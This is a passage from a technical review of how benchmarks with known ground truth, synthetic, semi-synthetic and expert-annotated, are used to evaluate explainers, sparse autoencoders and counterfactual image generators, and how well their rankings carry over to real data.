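Human rewriting is expensive but affordable for short texts. Abraham and colleagues paid 25 cents per edit, or about $3,200 for the 12,790 edited reviews. Star ratings, five per text, added about $2,600, and the aspect labels cost extra. LIBERTy's texts are over 300 words long, so paying a person to rewrite one would cost more than 25 cents. With a language model, each extra pair costs only another call to the model, and most of the effort goes into the equations, templates and checks.

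The two methods also control different things. A crowdworker starts from something a real diner wrote and can leave most of it untouched, although the edits varied widely. Abraham and colleagues measured how much of each text had changed and found one peak near 28% and another near 77%. LIBERTy can set how often two attributes occur together and work out what else would have been different if an applicant had been a woman, neither of which a crowdworker can do.

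As a result, the reference values measure different effects. CEBaB measures how the output changes if the review criticises the food and nothing else changes, while LIBERTy measures how it changes if the applicant's gender changes along with everything that depends on gender. An explainer could estimate one effect well and the other badly, so a drop in rank from CEBaB to LIBERTy does not necessarily mean that the method is bad.

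### Known features inside a network

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, before it predicts the next word. Many researchers believe each vector is roughly a sum of a few "features", directions that stand for concepts such as "dog" or "French". A sparse autoencoder is a network designed to recover these features. Its encoder converts the vector into thousands of values called latents, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the vector. Researchers cannot directly check whether the recovered features are correct, because nobody knows a language model's true features.

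Researchers have long tested sparse autoencoders on artificial vectors with known features. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for instance, divides the features into groups and draws the active ones for each vector from a single group, so that features in a group tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, object that such datasets are usually small and differ from paper to paper. Their replacement has 16,384 features and generates each vector as follows:

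1. Draw a random number for each feature from a joint distribution with built-in correlations. The feature is active if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common the feature should be.
2. Draw a strength c for each active feature.
3. Arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, like "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal". Switch off any feature whose parent is inactive, and allow only one active child per parent.
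4. Multiply each feature's direction d by its strength, and add everything up together with a constant b:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

The target frequencies range from 40% for the most common features to 0.05% for the rarest, and about 34 features are active at a time. The vectors have only 768 entries, so the 16,384 feature directions can't all be perpendicular. These directions overlap slightly, as researchers believe features in language models do, so a strongly active feature looks like weak activity in many others.

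Every step here is an equation that the experimenter wrote, and the process does not end with GPT-4o. The data ground truth and model ground truth are the same because no trained classifier is involved that could have learned something other than these equations.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score the autoencoder on three metrics. Explained variance measures how well it rebuilds the vectors, and researchers can also measure this on a real language model. The other two metrics can only be computed when the features are known. One is the average cosine similarity between the directions of paired latents and features. The other is the F1 score of each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature.

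The difference matters because an autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well using latents that don't match the true features. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength. One latent that points halfway between them reconstructs their contribution perfectly, but its cosine similarity with each is only 0.71. If the features instead occur independently, each 5% of the time, and the latent is active whenever either feature is, it detects the first feature with an F1 score of about 0.68.

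Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of autoencoder at several levels of sparsity. The Matryoshka type, which has to rebuild the vector from the first few latents alone as well as from all of them, was the best at finding features. It reached an F1 score of about 0.88 despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but was poor at finding features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shortened the vectors to make the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its feature scores fell, because it was using the accidental overlaps to rebuild the vectors. On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, only the rise in explained variance would have been visible.

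No type of autoencoder came close to a perfect score. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was available. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound because an autoencoder that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. They also say that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. Their results support the first claim, but the experiment can't test the second because it makes the assumption true by design. A real language model might violate the assumption, which could cause further failures.

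One could also object that the test is impossible to pass, because the autoencoders have only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. At least three quarters of the features therefore have no latent of their own, and mixing some of them together improves the reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately, because autoencoders for real language models are probably also too small, and they consider clean recovery under these conditions to be the goal. A low score therefore combines the effects of too few latents and a poor method, which a run with more latents could help to separate.

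### Checking other benchmarks against known features

Researchers can also use known features to test the measures themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders trained on real language models. He trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic vectors, built synthetic versions of three kinds of SAEBench test, and checked whether autoencoders that had recovered more of the true features scored higher. For comparison, he included autoencoders with random or scrambled weights and one that was perfect by construction.

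One of the tests, spurious correlation removal, resembles the problem in Bex. It trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together (for example, every doctor is a man), deletes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin found that when the test deletes many latents, its scores correlate negatively with the true quality of the autoencoder. On a real language model, Gemma 2, the scores for deleting 500 latents fell as the autoencoder was trained, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

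Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma 2, training each three times, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, on which Matching Pursuit does best even though it doesn't find the features.

The synthetic check could not include two of the SAEBench tests because they need features with a meaning in ordinary language, which synthetic features lack. In one test, a language model describes in words what a latent responds to. The other test changes facts about named things, such as the country a city is in.

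## How far synthetic results carry over to real data

A benchmark can measure explainers correctly on its own data and still give a ranking that holds nowhere else. DiCE may find more distinct faults than DiVE in classifiers of drawn letters, as Bex reports, while DiVE may be the better choice for a hospital with a classifier of brain scans. Knowing the generative process helps make the measurement correct, but only results on other data can show whether the ranking transfers.

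Some findings carry over easily to real data. Lee and colleagues used a handcrafted network to expose a bug in a popular software library, and the bug mattered to everyone who used that part of the library. They say they want a controlled environment for testing explainers and aren't trying to replicate real-world scenarios. Rankings of explainers are harder to carry over because they depend on how often each kind of difficulty occurs, which the experimenter decides in synthetic data.

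Researchers in face recognition test transfer directly. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) requires a synthetic benchmark to preserve at least the order of the models, so that a model that ranks higher on real faces also ranks higher on synthetic ones. It measures this with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. No study seems to have measured this directly for explainers, so the evidence on transfer comes from experiments run for other purposes.

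### What real data adds

Unlike a Bex picture, a photograph depends on many things that nobody recorded, and a classifier may respond to any of them. An explainer run on photographs can discover such attributes, but one that searches the Bex latent space can find only those the designers included.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, gives examples of dependences that nobody planted. Their explainer, SCE, made a CelebA classifier stop predicting "smiling" either by covering the smile with heavy makeup or by outlining the face in black without changing the mouth. CelebA has no label for such an outline. For a classifier of blond hair, SCE sometimes changed the prediction by altering male or female features. These dependences are more interesting than planted ones such as a font, but they are harder to verify.

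Classifiers used on real data are also often pretrained on other data. Bender and colleagues started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on each dataset. For one dataset, they selected microscope images of tissue from Camelyon17 so that all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign samples from another. This selection created the correlation between hospital and malignancy, but the differences between the hospitals' images are real, and no one has a complete list of them.

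### How the generating process can pick the winner

In *Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi (2025) object that any procedure for generating synthetic data or explanations could introduce bias and make the evaluation unreliable. They don't demonstrate such a bias, but a study of medical statistics does.

Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021), in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, examined methods that estimate how much a treatment helps a particular kind of patient. This field has its own missing answer key, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Researchers therefore simulate the outcomes. Let μ₁(x) be the expected outcome with treatment for a patient with characteristics x, and μ₀(x) the expected outcome without it. The effect to estimate is

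τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

An indirect method estimates the two outcomes and subtracts one from the other. A direct method estimates τ itself, which is easier when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. For example, many things determine a person's blood pressure, but a drug might lower it by about the same amount in everyone.

The most popular benchmark, IHDP, takes 25 real characteristics of 747 premature infants and simulates their outcomes with the formulas

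μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β) and μ₁(x) = xβ − ω

where β is a list of random weights, most of them zero, and A and ω are offsets. In an earlier study, a neural network called TARNet, which is an indirect method, had an average error of 0.88 on this benchmark. Causal forest, a direct method that uses decision trees, had an average error of 3.8.

The formulas explain much of this gap. If s is xβ and we ignore the offsets, the effect is s − eˢ, which is −1 at s = 0, about −1.7 at s = 1 and about −17 at s = 3. The exponential appears in only one of the two outcomes, so subtraction doesn't remove it, and the effect that the direct method estimates is no simpler than the outcomes. Decision trees have a further problem because they predict by averaging similar training cases, which works badly at the steep end of the exponential, where there are few cases.

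The scoring made the gap between the neural networks and the tree-based methods look larger. IHDP is a family of simulated datasets, and the spread of the treatment effect τ within a dataset ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across the 100 that Curth and colleagues used. A few extreme datasets dominate the average error, but the tree-based methods did better than the neural networks on the mild ones. The extreme datasets are also the least realistic, because the treatment greatly harms some infants in them, which doesn't fit the results of the original trial.

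Curth and colleagues then kept the same infants and characteristics but changed one formula, adding μ₀ to μ₁. This cancelled the exponential and made τ linear. Almost every conclusion about the methods' relative performance reversed, and causal forest did best throughout.

Results on Bex may also depend on its labelling rule. The label alternates along the list of characters, so a gradient is a poor guide to it, because a gradient describes only the effect of a small step. If the label instead depended on whether a letter tilted left or right, a gradient could point steadily towards the boundary, and the explainers that follow gradients might do better. Velázquez Dorta varied the planted fonts but not the labelling rule.

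Kareem and colleagues object that the Bex results rest on a single synthetic dataset, which is a more serious problem than it may first appear. DiCE, xGEM and StylEx take the top three places in all four main settings, and Latent-CF comes last. But the settings share an alphabet, a generator and a labelling rule, so the agreement shows only that the ranking is fairly stable when the planted fonts change.

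Curth and colleagues want researchers to keep using simulated data, which lets them vary one condition at a time. They recommend using several kinds of benchmark, stating which methods the data is likely to favour, and comparing methods that differ in one respect. Bex partly meets the last recommendation because every search uses the same generator, but most of the searches still differ in several ways.

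### Experts as an alternative answer key

Alfeo and colleagues ask people who know the subject instead of using generated data. Koerber Tissue, which builds tissue-paper machines, supplied more than 650 records of test measurements, each describing the raw paper, the machine settings and the finished product. The classifiers had to predict whether the finished paper's bulk, and separately its resistance, was low, medium or high.

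Experts in tissue production and analysts of machine data agreed on how informative each feature should be, again on a scale of low, medium and high. For both predictions they gave "high" to the type of product, the number of layers and whether the raw paper is structured.

Alfeo and colleagues used these ratings to compare SHAP with their own method, BoCSoR, which derives feature importance from counterfactuals:

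1. Select the records of one class that lie close to records of another class.
2. From each selected record, move in steps towards its nearest neighbours in the other class until the classifier's prediction changes. The nearest point where this happens is the counterfactual.
3. Put the original value of one feature back into the counterfactual, and check whether the original prediction returns. Repeat for each feature.
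4. Count how often each feature restores the prediction by itself.

They then divided each explainer's ranking into three levels of the same sizes as the experts' levels and counted the matches. A random ranking would match about 36% of the features for bulk and 38% for resistance. BoCSoR agreed with the experts more often than SHAP in most comparisons, although SHAP did better for one of the three levels of bulk.

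The experts' ratings describe how paper behaves, so this test has the same weakness as any score based on data ground truth. The experts may also be wrong. The classifier's average F1 score was 0.82 for bulk and 0.71 for resistance, and Alfeo and colleagues suggest that its weaker performance on resistance partly explains the lower agreement there. Their test is still a reasonable way to check whether an explanation will make sense to people at the factory.

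### Do rankings agree across datasets?

Bender and colleagues come closest to testing transfer for counterfactual explainers, because they ran the same four methods (ACE, DiME, FastDiME and SCE) on synthetic and real images. All four use a diffusion model in their search. The synthetic dataset was Square, in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background correlates with the label.

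They report four measures for every dataset. The flip rate is the share of attempts that changed the classifier's prediction. Robustness is the share of those changes that also worked on a copy of the classifier, which they trained to imitate the original from different starting weights. Sparsity is high when an explanation concentrates its changes in few attributes, and diversity is high when two explanations of the same image change different things. Bender and colleagues don't calculate rank correlations between datasets, but their published scores give these values:

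| Measure | Square and CelebA smile | Square and CelebA blond | Square and Camelyon17 | CelebA smile and Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | −0.32 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Robustness | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Sparsity | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Diversity | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Four explainers can be ranked in only 24 ways, and a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance one time in six, so no single value here means much. Taken together, the values suggest that the ranking on Square resembles the rankings on faces, except on flip rate for smiles, but is a poor guide to the ranking on tissue samples. The ranking on smiles is no better a guide to tissue samples, except on flip rate, so poor transfer isn't peculiar to synthetic data.

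Rank correlations also don't show how large the differences are. ACE changed the prediction for 99% of the smile images and 3.4% of the Square images, while SCE changed it for 81% and 100%. ACE's perfect robustness score on Square comes from that 3.4%, which may be why Bender and colleagues count SCE, which scored 96.1%, as the best method there.

The likely cause is that SCE's search follows the gradients of a smoothed imitation of the classifier, which helps it cross regions where the original classifier's output is nearly flat. When Bender and colleagues removed the smoothing, SCE's flip rate on Square fell from 100% to 2%, close to ACE's. Smoothing thus helps far more on Square than on the photographs of smiles, much as the IHDP formulas favor indirect methods. SCE may deserve its lead, but its developers also chose the datasets and most of the measures.

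*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found a similar problem when it compared eight feature attribution methods on six network architectures and four image datasets. It removed either the most or the least relevant parts of each image first, and found that different settings can produce different rankings of the methods. Rankings were highly consistent only between successive stages of the same training run. Earlier proposals for making evaluation consistent did no better than simple baselines on a wider range of models and datasets.

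*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) offers indirect evidence. It tests generators that change an attribute of an image, such as the thickness of a digit, along with whatever else should change as a result. These generators don't explain a classifier's decisions, but many explainers depend on a generator of some kind. The synthetic dataset is MorphoMNIST, which alters the thickness and brightness of handwritten digits by known operations. The real datasets are CelebA and ADNI, a collection of brain scans from Alzheimer's research.

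They compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a version with several layers of latent variables (HVAE), and a generator trained against a second network (GAN). These are their FID scores for realism, where lower is better:

| Generator | MorphoMNIST | CelebA, two attributes | CelebA, four attributes | ADNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 5.4 | 22.0 | 35.7 | 74.7 |
| VAE | 10.1 | 66.4 | 59.4 | 278.2 |
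| GAN | 35.6 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 113.7 |

The method that ranked first on synthetic digits also ranked first in two of the three tests on real images. The GAN ranked last on digits but beat the VAE in every other test. The VAE tends to blur its images, which probably matters less for a digit than for a face or a brain.

Melistas and colleagues couldn't keep the generators identical across datasets. For example, the GAN design they used for faces failed to train on brain scans, so they adapted a different one. If a generator's rank changes between datasets, the change in design may be the reason. HVAE, the best generator overall, also failed to scale from the 64 by 64 pixel face images of the main comparison to 256 by 256 pixels, and no one could have predicted this from its results on small digits.

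### Brain images with a known change

Some researchers try to keep the known answer while making the images more realistic. Bender and colleagues did this by adding a copyright tag to CelebA photographs, mostly those with the same smile label. They knew exactly where the tag was, and the rest of each photograph stayed natural. With the tag added, DiME's robustness for smiles fell from 91.0% to 12.4%, and ACE's flip rate fell from 99% to 34%.

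The tagged photographs also allowed a more practical test. A simulated user who knows the true labels corrects those of the counterfactuals, and the experimenters retrain the classifier on them. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removes on data without the planted correlation. SCE had the highest gain on Square, the tagged photographs and Camelyon17, at 93.4%, 69.6% and 22.0% for the same type of classifier. The other three methods ranked in a different order on each dataset.

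In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models in Medical Imaging*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) construct the correct counterfactual image using SimBA, a simulator that deforms a template of a human brain in three ways. Subject effects change the whole brain to mimic differences between people. A task effect changes one small region, here the left insular cortex, to distinguish two classes. A target effect, which the generator must learn to add, changes another region, the right postcentral gyrus.

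SimBA makes two images of each simulated person, one with the target effect and one without it, and keeps the subject and task effects the same, so the second image is the true counterfactual of the first. Stanley and colleagues made such pairs for 2,002 simulated people, took one slice of 192 by 192 pixels from each brain, and tested the generators on a quarter of them.

Let z be the true change, which is the list of pixel differences between the two images in a pair, and let z̃ be the change that the generator made. The TEA metric (triangulation of effectiveness and amplification) splits z̃ into a part that points along z and a part at right angles to it:

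E = (z̃ · z) / ‖z‖²

A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E‖z‖)²)

Effectiveness, E, is 1 if the generator made the full intended change, and amplification, A, is 0 if it changed nothing else. Suppose an image has two pixels, the intended change is (4, 0) and the generator's change is (3, 2). Then E = 12/16 = 0.75 and A = √(13 − 9) = 2. The generator made three quarters of the intended change and also changed the second pixel by 2.

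Stanley and colleagues tested two generators, HVAE and MACAW. In a typical example, MACAW added the target effect but also altered pixels all over the brain (E = 0.895, A = 2.238). HVAE added the effect almost perfectly and left one stray pixel (E = 0.994, A = 1.310). Across the test images, MACAW's unwanted changes were larger for people whose brains were far from the average, perhaps because its training data included few such brains. HVAE tended to be less effective on unusual brains, but its unwanted changes did not increase similarly. Developers can act on such findings, for example by adding unusual brains to the training data.

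They also trained a pseudo-oracle to recognise the target effect. It detected the effect in 100% of the true counterfactuals, 98.0% of MACAW's and 83.9% of HVAE's, so it scored the worse generator higher. It failed to detect the effect in some HVAE images whose effectiveness was at or near 1. Testing the pseudo-oracle on true images would not have revealed this problem, since it made no mistakes on them. Experimenters who judge generated CelebA faces with a second network run the same risk and have no true counterfactuals to check against.

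TEA compares images pixel by pixel, so a deformation drawn slightly to one side would lower the effectiveness and raise the amplification even if a radiologist saw no difference. Stanley and colleagues caution that a generator may perform differently on other types of medical image, and they tested only one local deformation and a simple causal structure. TEA also requires a single correct change, but several changes could alter a classifier's prediction, so a version for explainers would have to compare each explanation with several correct answers.

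Real pairs of images occasionally exist. Stanley and colleagues mention people who travel between hospitals to be scanned on different machines, and patients scanned repeatedly over the years. Curth and colleagues discuss a similar idea for treatment effects, using one twin as the counterfactual for the other. Such pairs are scarce, and the experimenter can't choose what differs within a pair.

Another option is to fit a model to real data and generate new examples from it. Liu and colleagues describe a similar way to convert real tables into synthetic ones that resemble them. Curth and colleagues warn that such data will probably favour the methods most closely related to the model that generated it. A benchmark for image explainers that uses a learned generator could similarly favour, for instance, explainers developed with that type of generator.

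### Realistic pictures and realistic causes

An image can look natural while the causal structure behind it is crude. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, review datasets for networks that try to recover the causes behind an image and the links between them. They ask for enough variables, both numerical and categorical, with a meaning in the real world. They also want confounders, which are variables that influence both a cause and its effect and are often hidden, and three basic patterns:

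- a chain, in which A affects B and B affects C
- a fork, in which B affects both A and C
- a collider, in which A and C both affect B

None of the four common synthetic datasets they review has all three causal patterns (chain, fork and collider), and by their analysis none has a confounder. In Pendulum, for example, the angle of the pendulum affects both the length and the position of its shadow, which makes a fork. The position of the light also affects the shadow's length, which makes a collider, but the dataset has no chain. Bex has an even simpler structure, because five of its seven attributes are unrelated to the label.

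Someone still has to supply the causal structure when the data are real photographs. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed criticise a commonly used causal diagram for CelebA in which gender affects whether a person's eyes are open. Another diagram implies that age and gender are independent, but statistical tests showed that they are related in the photographs. Earlier researchers discarded photographs until the two were independent, whereas Sadeghi and Abd Almageed suspect a hidden confounder. Their argument that age doesn't cause baldness because some young people are bald is less convincing, since a cause can make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it.

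They accept that models trained only on synthetic data may not work well in practice, and compare this to the gap between the laboratory and deployment in other sciences. They propose refining the model afterwards on real data, which makes sense for a network that learns from examples. But many explainers have only a few settings to adjust, so researchers can't rely on further training to close the gap and have to measure it.

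The main types of benchmark compare as follows:

| Type | Control | Realism | Cost | What a score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, such as Bex and Square | The experimenter sets every attribute and correlation | Low | Design work, then very little per example | The explainer finds or misses this kind of fault under these conditions |
| Semi-synthetic, such as tagged CelebA photographs and LIBERTy | The experimenter knows the planted change but not always everything that accompanies it | Medium to high, though the causes may be invented | A simulator, language model or human editors, plus checks | The explainer detects or misjudges a known change among realistic detail |
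| Real annotated, such as CelebA and the tissue-paper records | The experimenter chooses the examples and labels | High | Data collection and annotation, sometimes with experts | The explainer agrees with these labels, experts or second networks on this kind of data |
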